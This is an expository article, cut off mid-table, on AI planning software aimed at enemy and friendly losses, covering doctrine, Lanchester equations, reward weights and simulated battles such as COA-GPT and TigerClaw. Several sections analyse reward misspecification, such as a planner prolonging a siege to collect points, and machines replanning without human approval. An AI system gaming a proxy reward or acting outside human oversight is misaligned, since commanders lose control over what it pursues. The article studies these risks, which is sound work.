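# AI Military Planning Aimed at Enemy and Friendly Losses, and What It Leaves to Human Commanders

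## Background on attrition, military planning and command

Military planning is the work of deciding which units will do what, where and when to reach a goal. Parts of this work are now done by software, some of which is designed to meet an attrition objective, a goal defined entirely by losses: maximising the enemy's, minimising one's own, or maximising a weighted sum of the two. A common measure is the exchange ratio, which is enemy losses divided by friendly losses. If software can find the plan that inflicts the most losses and suffers the fewest, what is left for a commander to decide depends on how much of what matters in a war can be measured by counting losses, and on how far an armed force lets the software act on its own results.

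### Attrition and other ways of winning

*Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' basic statement of doctrine, describes attrition as the pursuit of victory through the cumulative destruction of the enemy's material by superior firepower. Commanders who fight this way treat the enemy as a collection of targets and judge progress by damage assessments, body counts and captured terrain. They expect results roughly in proportion to effort, and a surrender well before the enemy is completely destroyed, because its losses have become too heavy. *Warfighting* lists the Western Front of the First World War and most American operations in Vietnam as examples, though it says no war is purely attritional. A computer can score a list of targets, which partly explains why losses are such a convenient goal for software. A strict attrition objective is narrower than the style the Marines describe, since it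 gives no credit for captured terrain.

A force can also win by taking ground that the enemy cannot do without, or by breaking the enemy's cohesion so that intact units no longer work together. The U.S. Marine Corps calls this style manoeuvre and prefers it, though it warns that manoeuvre carries a greater chance of catastrophe when done incompetently. In the chapter *The Conduct of War*, the Corps still accepts extremely high attrition at selected points, provided that it disrupts the enemy's whole system. Two plans with the same body count can therefore differ greatly in value if one destroys a headquarters and the other an isolated rifle company.

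Many wars end in a settlement with an enemy who could have fought on. According to *Annihilation vs. Attrition*, an article from the Marine Corps Association, the German historian Hans Delbrück distinguished a strategy of annihilation, which seeks to overthrow the enemy in battle, from a strategy of attrition, which seeks an acceptable negotiated peace. The U.S. Marine Corps calls Delbrück's attrition "erosion" to distinguish it from attrition as a tactical style. Erosion works by making the consequences of resistance worse than the enemy's leaders will accept. *Attrition and exhaustion* uses the terms differently, with "attrition" meaning the reduction of an adversary's physical capacity to fight and "exhaustion" meaning the wearing down of its willingness. Destroyed vehicles are direct evidence about an enemy's capacity but only indirect evidence about its willingness.

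None of this makes attrition a mistake. A contributor to Military Strategy Magazine (2012) argued that attrition and manoeuvre are falsely opposed, and that both are tactical ideas of little use to a strategist. *Updating Defeat Mechanisms* reports that the analyst Franz-Stefan Gady more recently concluded that modern sensors make moving formations much easier to detect and counter, so armies will have to rely more on attrition. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, the military tendency towards destruction coincides with policy when the political aim is extreme, such as overthrowing a government, but may be at odds with policy when the aim is limited. An attrition objective should therefore be least misleading in a war for total victory and most misleading in a small war over the terms of a settlement.

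### The three levels of war

Suppose a brigade commander orders a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, to take a river crossing that two enemy companies hold. At the tactical level, officers decide how to beat those companies at that place, including where to put the artillery, when to lay smoke and which company goes over first. The operational level concerns campaigns, and links battles to the aims of the war. At this level, the crossing matters because a division can cross there and cut the road that supplies an enemy corps. Operational officers also decide when to refuse battle, and they may prefer to leave the two companies alone and cross elsewhere. At the strategic level, political leaders and senior commanders decide what the war is for, what forces to commit to it and on what terms to end it.

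A river crossing in Normandy shows how a local action can have value at a higher level of war. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a U.S. Army paper on planning in large-scale combat, recounts how the American 9th Infantry Division attacked across the Douve River in June 1944. The division took bridgeheads on 16 June and reached the west coast of the Cotentin Peninsula by 18 June, which cut off the German forces to the north. The port of Cherbourg fell on 27 June. Most of the bridgeheads' value lay in what followed, which a count of the men killed there would not have measured.

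Trade-offs at the operational level are hard to see from any one battle. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, notes that reinforcing one line of effort may bring local success while another line runs out of strength too early. The levels can also overlap. The Marine Corps observes that in small wars and peacekeeping, a junior leader's tactical action may have strategic consequences. The battalion at the river, for example, might win its fight but wreck a negotiation.

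### How a staff makes a plan

The battalion's staff, a group of officers who handle intelligence, operations, supply and so on for the commander, turns the brigade's order into a plan. Their main product is the course of action, a candidate plan that sets out which units do what, where and when. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual, lists seven planning steps, which the table applies to the river crossing. The table's last column marks work that software can do or help with, though not always reliably enough for battle.

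| Step | At the river crossing | Work for software |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | The staff gathers maps, orders and unit reports and sets a timetable | Collating reports and maps |
| Mission analysis | The staff works out the task, its purpose and the constraints, such as the current and the banks | Extracting tasks from the written order; layering terrain and weather data |
| Course of action development | The staff drafts several plans, perhaps a direct assault, a boat crossing upstream and a feint | Generating candidate plans |
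| Course of action analysis | The staff wargames each plan against the likely enemy response | Simulating moves; estimating casualties |
| Comparison | The staff weighs the plans against agreed criteria | Scoring and ranking |
| Approval | The commander picks, alters or rejects a plan | Recommending, or choosing if the commander allows it |
| Orders production | The staff writes and sends the order | Drafting text and map overlays |

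Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose to automate everything from mission analysis to the recommendation of a plan. In their design, a language model reads the higher headquarters' order, other models combine maps and sensor reports into a picture of the enemy, and a simulation runs the candidate plans against the enemy's most likely plan. They argue that, given good data on routes, enemy positions and friendly assets, current AI can generate all the possible options. Their illustration, a simplified battalion attack on one hill and one road, is weak support for such a large claim, and they do not test the design. Some components already exist, including digital terrain mapping and rule-based combat simulation.

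Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, are much more doubtful. In experiments at the U.S. Army War College, they found that language models could not calculate reliably, reason about real geography or remember what lay outside a limited span of text. The system in one of their July 2025 wargames ran GPT-4o, which is much weaker than later models, so these technical failings are a poor guide to systems in late 2026. They concede that the technology has advanced. Their deeper objection is that planning needs human judgement, which better models would still not supply.

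Losses enter the process mainly at the wargame. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staff officers, sets out turns of action, reaction and counteraction. For example, the battalion sends boats across, and the intelligence officer, playing the enemy, counterattacks the landing. The staff then adjusts its own move, perhaps by shifting artillery on to the counterattack. After each turn the wargame's leader rules on what happened, commonly with a calculator that uses each side's combat power to estimate relative strength and casualties. The leader corrects that estimate for morale and other conditions, and relies on judgement alone for the effects on the population. Casualty estimation was therefore among the most mechanical parts of staff work even before machine learning. An attrition objective makes this estimate the only test of a plan. Even Park and colleagues, who would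 automate a great deal, rank plans by probability of success and reliability as well as estimated damage.

Lack of time pushes staffs towards automation. Under the Army's rule of thumb, a headquarters spends no more than a third of the available time on its own planning and leaves the rest to subordinate units. Harrell estimates that a properly manned division planning cell needs about two days to complete the planning process, and thinks completing it every day is unrealistic. Divisions therefore plan in parallel, with one cell controlling the current fight, another refining the plan for the next, and another planning the one after that. When the plan no longer fits events, officers can adjust the existing order through a shorter procedure, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process. Software that replans in seconds would be as much an alternative to that procedure as to the two-day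 process.

### What commanders add to a plan

Military writers often divide command into an art and a science. Wilcox and Metcalf define the art of command as the "creative and skillful exercise of authority through timely decision-making and leadership", and the science of control as the systems and procedures that support it. They attribute both definitions to current Army doctrine, but this is slightly out of date. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012) used both terms, while the 2019 edition dropped the formal definitions but still treats the decision on how much to delegate as part of the art of command. The distinction remains useful. Rates of march, weapon ranges and casualty estimates belong to the science, but deciding whether a crossing is worth the casualties is part of the art, however good the estimates become.

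Mission command is the doctrine that commanders give the purpose and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The U.S. Army justifies it on the grounds that war is disorderly, no plan covers every possibility, and the officer on the spot often knows more than the headquarters. How much freedom to give depends on the task. A river crossing, which the Army calls a wet gap crossing, needs tight central control because many units must coordinate closely, while a pursuit leaves more room for initiative. Commanders may delegate authority but not responsibility, and they keep some decisions for themselves.

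The commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants, keeps delegated decisions directed at the same goal. Under Army doctrine, commanders prepare it personally. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British forces in Burma, recalled that he never wrote a whole operation order during the war but always drafted the intention himself. For the river crossing, the intent might read, "Open the crossing by dawn so that the division can cut the supply road; keep the bridge fit for tanks." If the enemy blows up the bridge at midnight, a company commander who has read it can look for a ford without waiting for new orders.

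Ulysses Grant's 1864 instructions to William Sherman, which the Army reprints as a model, superficially resemble an attrition objective. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and do all the damage he could to the enemy's war resources, and left the method to him. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. His reply showed that he understood the purpose of the damage, which a count of losses would not capture.

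### How software receives a goal, and how far it may act on it

Software has no such understanding to fall back on unless its designers or users supply a substitute. In reinforcement learning, the software learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, often over very many simulated battles. A reward function says how many points each event earns or costs. The simplest attrition version is

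reward = E − wF

where E is enemy losses, F is friendly losses and w is the weight that the designer puts on a friendly loss. A language-model planner works differently. It has learned from large amounts of text, reads the order and the situation as words, and writes out a plan. An attrition objective can reach it through the prompt, through further training, or only afterwards, when a simulator scores its plans by losses.

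Either way, the losses are usually a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the commander wants. Suppose the battalion has two plans. Shelling the defenders from the near bank kills 60 of them, with 5 friendly losses, but leaves the enemy holding the crossing. An assault across the river kills 40, with 25 friendly losses, and takes the crossing. With w set at 1, the shelling scores 55 and the assault 15, so the software recommends the plan that fails the mission. A bonus of more than 40 points for taking the crossing would reverse the ranking, but someone has to set that bonus, which amounts to deciding how many lives the crossing is worth.

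An armed force can give such software very different amounts of authority, and arguments about "AI command" often run three degrees of takeover together:

- The machine suggests plans. It offers the battalion commander four ways across with a casualty estimate for each, and the commander picks one or throws them all out. This is a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides.
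- The machine chooses among plans. People still set the goal and may hold a veto, but the software selects the crossing site and the scheme of attack.
- The machine replans during the battle without asking. When the bridge goes down, it moves the assault to a ford and redirects the artillery while the commander is still reading the first report.

A person "in the loop" must approve each action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches a system that acts unless someone intervenes. Machines can make choices under either arrangement. If they replan without asking, people are on the loop at most, and the quality of the original instructions matters a great deal. This is why some analysts forecast that intent will become the last order a human gives. Wilcox and Metcalf call staff work "agentic" when machines make decisions autonomously in pursuit of an objective, which covers both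 choosing and replanning.

In practice, a machine's suggestion can become the decision without any change in the rules. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Wilcox and Metcalf report that in one War College wargame, a player defended a machine's plan because the machine had approved it, even after the team had seen that the plan ignored its resource limits. They call their evidence anecdotal, but the episode shows how a commander could keep formal authority over a decision while exercising little judgement in making it.

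### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can establish what follows from a given objective, for instance that a planner with no reward for the crossing has no reason to take it, but not that any army would build such a planner. Simulations show what actual software does, but only under the simulator's rules. If those rules leave out morale, civilians or surrender, even a very favorable exchange ratio is not evidence about them.

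Trials with officers involve the people who would use the plans. They can measure how quickly a staff works with a machine, how experts rate the machine's plans, and when the staff trusts it too much. But the participants know that nobody will die, and the models tested are often out of date by the time people read the results.

Real wars have stakes that trials lack, but many causes act at once in them and much of the record is secret. Some of the most instructive records are about people rather than software. American body counts in Vietnam and Ukraine's scheme of awarding points for confirmed hits show how soldiers respond to a count of enemy losses. Software might respond differently, since it has no career to protect but may exploit a badly written score more thoroughly than any officer.

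Laws and military policies establish which decisions a state reserves for people, but a rule that a human must approve every strike does not show how long that person spends reviewing each one. Expert forecasts are weaker evidence about the future than the other sources are about their own subjects, because nobody has yet observed what the experts are predicting. Forecasts are useful for the reasons experts give, which readers can test against the simulations, trials and wartime records.

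## What theory says a planner aimed at losses will choose

Software must predict losses before it can compare plans by them. Many combat simulations base their loss predictions on equations that Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, and M. Osipov, writing in Russia, worked out independently during the First World War. The equations are simple enough to solve by hand, which makes it easy to see what an attrition objective rewards.

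### Lanchester's square law

Suppose Blue has B soldiers and Red has R, all within sight and range of each other. Every minute, each Blue soldier puts b Red soldiers out of action and each Red soldier puts r Blue soldiers out of action, where b and r are small fractions. Each side then shrinks at a rate that depends only on the size of the other:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Multiplying the first equation by 2bB and the second by 2rR gives the same right-hand side, −2brBR. The quantities bB² and rR² therefore fall at the same rate, and the difference between them stays the same throughout the battle:

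bB² − rR² = constant

If the difference is positive at the start, Red's numbers reach zero first and Blue wins. MacKay's *Lanchester combat models* (2005) calls bB² and rR² the fighting strengths of the two sides. Fighting strength rises with the square of numbers but only in proportion to effectiveness, so a force outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to match its opponent's fighting strength.

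If 100 Blue soldiers fight 80 equally effective Red ones, Blue destroys all 80 and has √(100² − 80²) = 60 survivors. If Blue can instead catch Red in two successive groups of 40, the first fight leaves √(100² − 40²), or about 92, and the second leaves about 82. Blue destroys 80 enemies either way, but loses 18 soldiers instead of 40, and the exchange ratio rises from 2 to about 4.6. MacKay shows that splitting a force into N equal parts, which the enemy fights one at a time, cuts its fighting strength N-fold. In his example, a force is outnumbered two to one, but its soldiers are three times as effective as the enemy's. It loses a single pitched battle, but if it can split the enemy in half, it wins with nearly 60% of its soldiers left.

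Massing one's own soldiers also reduces losses. Against the undivided enemy force of 80, a Blue force of 200 would lose about 17, fewer than half as many as the force of 100. An optimiser scored on losses will therefore tend to concentrate its own force and pick off isolated parts of the enemy's, even if nobody has programmed it to do either. In a related model, *Optimal fire allocation in a combat model of mixed NCW type* (2021) finds that a force facing several kinds of enemy unit should put all its fire on one kind at a time, in order of a "threatening rate". In one worked case the rates are 0.2, 0.45 and 0.04, and the best opening is to fire only at the units rated 0.45.

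Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, studied a commander who divides a force among separate battlefields and cannot move it afterwards. They proved that a plan to maximise enemy losses can give every battlefield except at most one either no soldiers or exactly enough to wipe out the enemy there. This is because the first few soldiers sent against a large force achieve very little before they die, while soldiers added to them achieve more.

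Maximising enemy losses and maximising the exchange ratio can produce opposite plans. For example, let Blue have 90 soldiers and let Red hold one position with 100 and another with 30. All soldiers are equally effective, and nobody in this model retreats. Sending all 90 against the 100 kills about 56, while sending 30 against the small position and 60 against the large one kills only 50. An optimiser that maximises enemy losses therefore sends everyone to the large position, where all 90 die and Red still holds both positions. An optimiser that maximises the exchange ratio, or its own survivors, sends everyone to the small position, kills 30 and loses about 5. Slavík and Švígler point out that maximising enemy losses can lead to a plan that wins nowhere even when one victory is available.

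### How well the law fits real battles

The case for destroying an enemy piecemeal depends on the square law. MacKay also describes a linear law, which suits artillery firing blindly into an area. Fighting strength under this law is proportional to numbers, so a force of 100 that destroys a force of 80 has 20 survivors whether it fights the 80 together or in two groups. A third law, the logarithmic law, makes a side's losses depend only on its own size, so massing soldiers only exposes more of them. A planner that uses the wrong law could therefore recommend the wrong plan, even if its calculations are precise.

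The square law's best-known success is Iwo Jima, where American forces attacked about 21,500 Japanese defenders in February and March 1945. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel fitted the law to daily American troop numbers and judged by eye that the match was good. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the exercise and found that Engel's model had an R² of 0.9937, where 1 means the model fits the data perfectly. However, the linear law scored 0.90 and the logarithmic law 0.94 on the same data. No daily record of Japanese losses exists, so half of the model went untested. The law also assumes that the defenders' effectiveness is constant, but when Stymfal calculated it day by day, it varied widely and drifted downwards.

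The square law does badly at Kursk, the 1943 battle between German and Soviet armies, which has daily figures for both sides. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used each battle's earlier days to predict the next day's losses. At Iwo Jima the square law's R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.93, depending on how many earlier days they used. At Kursk it was negative for both armies, so guessing the average daily loss would have been more accurate. Liang and colleagues were promoting a rival model, but earlier researchers with no such stake had also found that the square law fit Kursk poorly.

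*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) found that Soviet losses at Kursk, relative to German ones, tended to be heavier on days when the Soviet numerical advantage was greater, with a correlation of 0.70. Under the square law, a greater advantage should have made them lighter. Commanders may have sent more troops where they expected heavier losses, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern. They also found that, from the fourth day on, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in the battle, whereas the law assumes that more soldiers fire more.

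Results for the Ardennes, the German winter offensive of 1944, are no better. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) concludes that neither the linear nor the square law fits the campaign. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the three laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently fitted better than the others. Pincombe and colleagues describe another analysis of Kursk, by Lucas and J. A. Dinges. Dividing the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawal, raised R² to about 0.8 for all three laws. But using the average loss in each phase, with no Lanchester equation, also gave about 0.8, so the type of fighting apparently predicted losses better than the number of soldiers did.

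Lucas and Turkes concluded that it hardly matters which law an analyst uses, since with the right coefficients they all give about the same result. That may be true of past battles, but a planner has to compare battles that have not happened, including ones in which it has split the enemy in two, and the laws disagree sharply about those. MacKay thinks this family of models is little use for predicting a particular battle, although he values the basic model for teaching. He expects complex modern simulations to do much better if their many assumptions are correct. The general advice to concentrate is far older than Lanchester and still holds despite these failures, but the casualty estimates a machine would use to choose between two fairly similar plans are much less reliable.

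### Assigning weapons to targets

Lanchester's equations treat all soldiers on a side as interchangeable. An air defence battery with a few missiles and many incoming aircraft has to decide which missile to fire at which aircraft, and operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state it as the task of finding the assignment that makes this sum as small as possible:

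V₁S₁ + V₂S₂ + … + VₙSₙ

Here V is the value of each target and S is its probability of surviving. S is the product of the probabilities that each weapon fired at the target will miss. If two weapons each have a 0.5 chance of hitting a target, its chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table gives the expected surviving value for two such weapons and two targets, under two sets of target values.

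| Assignment | Targets worth 10 and 6 | Targets worth 20 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One shot at each | 5 + 3 = **8** | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Both shots at the first | 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 | 5 + 6 = **11** |
| Both shots at the second | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 | 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 |

With values of 10 and 6, the best plan is one shot at each target. Raising the first value to 20 makes it better to fire both shots at the first target, even though the weapons and aircraft are the same. The switch comes when the first target is worth exactly twice the second. Because a second shot at the same target achieves less than the first, the formula, unlike the square law, favours spreading fire unless some targets are worth much more than others.

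The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, but this matters less in practice than it used to. Pytlak and colleagues report that recent methods can solve fixed problems with more than 10,000 weapons and targets, and they propose solving the problem again whenever new targets appear. Software can also help fill in the value table, for example by estimating the probability that a particular aircraft will strike a protected site. But however fast the solver is, people still have to judge how much a power station is worth compared with a barracks or a hospital.

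### Putting a price on friendly losses

A weapon-target formula of this kind leaves out friendly losses. The weighted objective introduced earlier, J = E − wF, subtracts w points for each one. Suppose the battalion at the river has three plans, with losses counted in vehicles. Plan A destroys 12 enemy vehicles, loses 8 and takes the crossing. Plan B destroys 6, loses 1 and does not take the crossing. Plan C is to do nothing.

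| Cost of a friendly loss (w) | Plan A: 12 − 8w | Plan B: 6 − w | Plan C | Plan chosen | Bonus above which A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 0 | A | none needed |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | B | 1 |
| 3 | −12 | 3 | 0 | B | 15 |
| 7 | −44 | −1 | 0 | C | 44 |

Plan A scores higher than Plan B when 12 − 8w is greater than 6 − w, which is when w is below 6/7, or about 0.86. Plan B scores highest from there up to w = 6, and above 6 the software recommends staying at home. A designer might treat w as a technical setting and raise it from 0.8 to 0.9 to make the software a little more careful. That change switches the recommendation from Plan A to Plan B, so the designer has decided that the battalion will not take the crossing.

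The last column shows how large a bonus for the crossing would reverse the decision. At w = 1 the bonus has to be more than 1 point, but at w = 3 it has to be more than 15. The bonus and w have to be set together, because a bonus that works well with one value of w may do nothing with another. Scoring by exchange ratio avoids w, but it picks B, with a ratio of 6 against 1.5 for A, however badly the division needs the crossing.

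As Plan C shows, a planner that weighs its own losses heavily needs a rule that commits its units, or a reward for achieving something, to give it a reason to fight. Slavík and Švígler use such a rule when they look for the plan with the most survivors. They require every unit to go to some battlefield, since otherwise the best strategy would be to avoid all fighting.

### What the formula leaves out

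A bonus for the crossing accounts for ground, but J still leaves out time. Even when the division must cross by dawn, a plan that takes an hour scores the same as one that takes a week if their losses are equal. Killing civilians in a village on the far bank does not lower the score. A strike on a depot just inside a neutral country adds to E like any other strike, though it may bring that country into the war.

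If E counts only the dead and the destroyed, a plan that persuades an enemy company to surrender scores worse than one that kills it. If E also counts prisoners, the two plans score the same, so the score does not favor the plan that spares the soldiers' lives.

J also leaves out the next battle, so a plan can score well by firing all the artillery ammunition or committing the last reserve. MacKay notes that the case for keeping a reserve lies outside Lanchester's models, and recalls that Churchill, visiting French headquarters in 1940, asked where the strategic reserve was and learned that there was none. J doesn't account for risk either if it uses average losses. A plan that is certain to lose 8 vehicles then scores the same as one that has a one-in-ten chance of losing 80 and otherwise loses none, although the second might destroy the battalion.

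Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, raises this objection in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* against COA-GPT, an experimental U.S. Army planner whose evaluation includes casualty counts. He argues that such counts may favour a plan that kills the most enemies over an encirclement that avoids needless attrition. They also leave out legitimacy, the will of the enemy and the population, and long-term consequences, so a force could win tactically and lose strategically. He adds that a plain count ignores whether one of the dead was a leader. Gallitelli is convincing about what the counts omit, but because he relies on doctrine and history rather than experiments with the software, he cannot show how often the omissions would change the recommended plan.

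### Adding terms, and deciding what they are worth

Mathematically, designers can add whatever is missing. In *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Norkin (2026) extends the weapon-target problem with a term for the cost of the weapons used and constraints for targets that a defender must hit almost without fail. If each shot has a 0.5 probability of hitting, for instance, a requirement of 95% certainty means the software must commit five shots to one target, regardless of its listed value. Slavík and Švígler cite earlier work whose objective counts civilian casualties.

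In Slavík and Švígler's model, the plan that maximises survivors under the square law masses the whole force in one place. If the plan must also win on every battlefield, the best choice is to divide the force in proportion to what each battlefield needs. So the omitted-values objection is wrong if it means that an optimiser can only count losses. Written weights also have an advantage over an officer's private judgement, because other people can read and debate them before anyone acts.

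But someone has to choose a weight for every new term and a threshold for every constraint. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, built a small test bench that scores synthetic plans on effectiveness, cost and risk, with default weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Those are reasonable placeholders for a research tool, and Vidra and colleagues name badly specified metrics as the main threat to the validity of their results. In an operational system, these weights would determine how many casualties an objective is worth, and a commander might never see the weights.

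Adding a consideration to the software does not guarantee that it affects the plans, either. During development, Vidra and colleagues discovered that one of their settings, which described how a scenario was framed, had no effect on the plans because the software stored it but never used it.

Constraints avoid some of the disagreement over weights, but they can rule out every plan. In the example with two Red positions, taking both would require at least 130 Blue soldiers, and Blue has 90. The software can report that no solution exists, but someone still has to decide whether to give up a position, wait for reinforcements or accept a higher risk to civilians. That decision is usually harder than the one the constraint was meant to settle.

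Fixing the weights before the battle is harder still. The crossing may be worth almost nothing by noon if another division cuts the enemy's supply road first, or far more than expected if the enemy blows up every other bridge. A designer could write rules for both cases but not for every case, and much of the relevant news comes from outside the battle.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several things and a machine whose reward covers only some of them, in a world of limited resources. Under certain conditions, optimising the incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's overall welfare arbitrarily low, roughly because the machine keeps taking resources from whatever the reward leaves out. A battalion's planner has only a few hours and a limited stock of shells, so it cannot go to that extreme, but it has the same incentive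 whenever sparing a village would use up time or ammunition. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects such failures to a problem in economics, in which an employer rewards what is easy to measure and gets more of that instead of what the employer wanted.

Including the real goal in the reward may not be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a case in which the final goal earns a large reward and a step towards it earns a small one. Software that maximises its average reward over a long period can score highest by staying at that step indefinitely. Inflicting enemy losses is such a step. If a siege yields a net 2 points a day, and taking the crossing yields 50 points and ends the fighting, a planner with no deadline scores higher by prolonging the siege if it can expect more than 25 further days of it. A deadline or a penalty for each day would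 remove the incentive, but the designer would have to foresee the need for one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that letting the person revise the reward over time can lead to better results, and they conclude that people should treat reward design as a continuing process. For a headquarters, that would mean the commander changing w, the bonus and the constraints as the battle develops. In another method, suggested by Norkin's two-objective version, the weights are left open and the software lists every plan that no other plan beats on all counts at once. If the list compared only enemy and friendly losses, it would include Plans A, B and C, and the commander would choose among actual results instead of guessing at a weight beforehand. Both methods need a person with the time and information to step in. Software that replans during the battle without human input keeps using the weights it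 started with unless someone interrupts to change them.

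## Simulated battles with software rewarded for losses inflicted and avoided

Researchers have let software fight simulated battles for points since at least 1981. Their experiments test whether planners behave as the theory predicts.

### From science-fiction fleets to an artificial commander

In June 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, set his program Eurisko to design a fleet for *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a science-fiction wargame in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on warships. Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles and used the results to revise both the designs and its own rules of thumb. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* reports about 10,000 battles, each lasting two to thirty minutes. An abstract reproduced in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions* describes several hundred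 rules and a national tournament of six knockout rounds, which Eurisko's fleet won.

Most human players spent their money on fancy weapons, while Eurisko chose many slow ships with many small weapons. Housman (1982) noted in *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications* that "Rocks" and nuclear missiles had won the first year's tournaments, not the wedge-shaped "Star Destroyers" many people expected. He drafted rule changes, partly because some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result.

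The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982. A damaged ship could now slow the whole fleet, so Eurisko's fleet destroyed its own damaged ships. An attrition objective would have counted each of those ships as a friendly loss, and a planner with a high w would have kept them. Eurisko could find this tactic because its objective was to win under the rules, not to achieve a favourable loss count.

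Lenat credited himself with 60% of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40%. He said that the program came up with all the innovative designs, but that he noticed flaws in its design rules that would otherwise have wasted a lot of time.

Almost forty years later the U.S. Army Research Laboratory tried something closer to a real battle. Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, rebuilt an Army training scenario called TigerClaw inside the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. An armoured task force must cross a wadi, a desert river valley, destroy the enemy on the far side and seize an objective called Lion. The researchers turned the game's siege tanks into Abrams tanks and took weapon ranges from public sources. They estimated how much damage each unit could do and survive, with the aim of making the fight balanced. Their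 reward function had four entries:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Enemy unit destroyed | +10 |
| Friendly unit crosses the wadi | +10 |
| Friendly unit lost | −10 |
| Friendly unit retreats back across | −10 |

This reward is the weighted objective with w set to 1, plus a bonus that makes a crossing worth as much as destroying one enemy unit. A unit that crosses, destroys one enemy unit and is then lost earns 10 points overall, more than it would earn by staying safe on the near bank. Reaching Lion, the task force's final objective, earns nothing by itself.

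Narayanan and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on 8,000 battles against one of the game's built-in opponents. Over 100 test battles, the agent scored slightly better than a human player who fought ten, and it lost fewer units. One player's ten battles are weak evidence of how the agent would compare with officers. In a second simulator, the agent's average losses were about 0.5, compared with about 4 for a rule-based commander that Army experts had written. The agent did this by fighting only with its tanks and infantry fighting vehicles and keeping its vulnerable units away from the enemy.

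A later TigerClaw agent needed much more practice. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) report in *COA-GPT* that it started from a single human demonstration and then fought 112,000 simulated battles. They point out that such an agent learns under fixed conditions and cannot readily adapt to a new enemy force or new terrain. Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, used a simpler simulator that scores kills, losses and urban areas held. They wrote that no AI agent had yet generally outperformed humans in wargaming.

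### A language model that gives each unit one order

COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich built at the same Army laboratory, avoids all that practice by using a version of the language model GPT-4. They gave it the TigerClaw mission, a description of the terrain, extracts from doctrine and the position of every unit on both sides. Within seconds it wrote one order for each of the 16 friendly units, either to advance to a point and fight whatever the unit met or to attack a particular enemy unit. Each unit then followed its order until the battle ended.

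With no commander, the enemy's ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at anything that came within range, while its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. For each variant of COA-GPT, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and ran each one ten times, for a total of 50 runs. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so nearly all the variation came from differences among the five plans, and the effective sample is smaller than 50.

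Even without human help, the text-only variant had a higher average score than all the earlier AI methods, including the agent that had fought 112,000 battles. The best variant, which used human comments, scored 3.4% below the human expert's average. These models are old as of late 2026, and their scores are weak evidence of what a current language model could do in the same test.

COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods and destroyed about as many enemy units, but its total score was higher. The difference must have come from getting units across the wadi and keeping them there. Gallitelli's objection that casualty counts reward needless killing applies only partly to this score, because the crossing bonus helped a plan with more friendly casualties score higher.

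The human expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that continuous control explains the difference in friendly losses, since the expert and the other AI methods could give new orders throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave orders only at the start. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of continuous control from the quality of the original plan. A fairer test would have limited the expert to one order per unit as well, or let COA-GPT replan.

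### When approaching the enemy pays as well as fighting

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype for much smaller units. A squad or platoon leader would draw up a plan in the mapping software that U.S. forces already carry, and the prototype would either simulate that plan or use reinforcement learning to look for a better one. Corbett set a limit of six hours, roughly the time such a leader has for planning, and ran the training on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

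The test pitted a friendly squad of about ten soldiers against a similar enemy squad in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at an Army training centre in California. The squad's task was to "attack to destroy", which means reducing the enemy until it can no longer fight. Corbett chose it as a simple task whose success is easy to measure, and gave it this reward table:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
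| Whole enemy squad killed (episode ends) | +5 |
| Whole friendly squad killed (episode ends) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Squad moves closer to the enemy | +0.002 per decision |
| Squad moves farther from the enemy | −0.0008 per decision |
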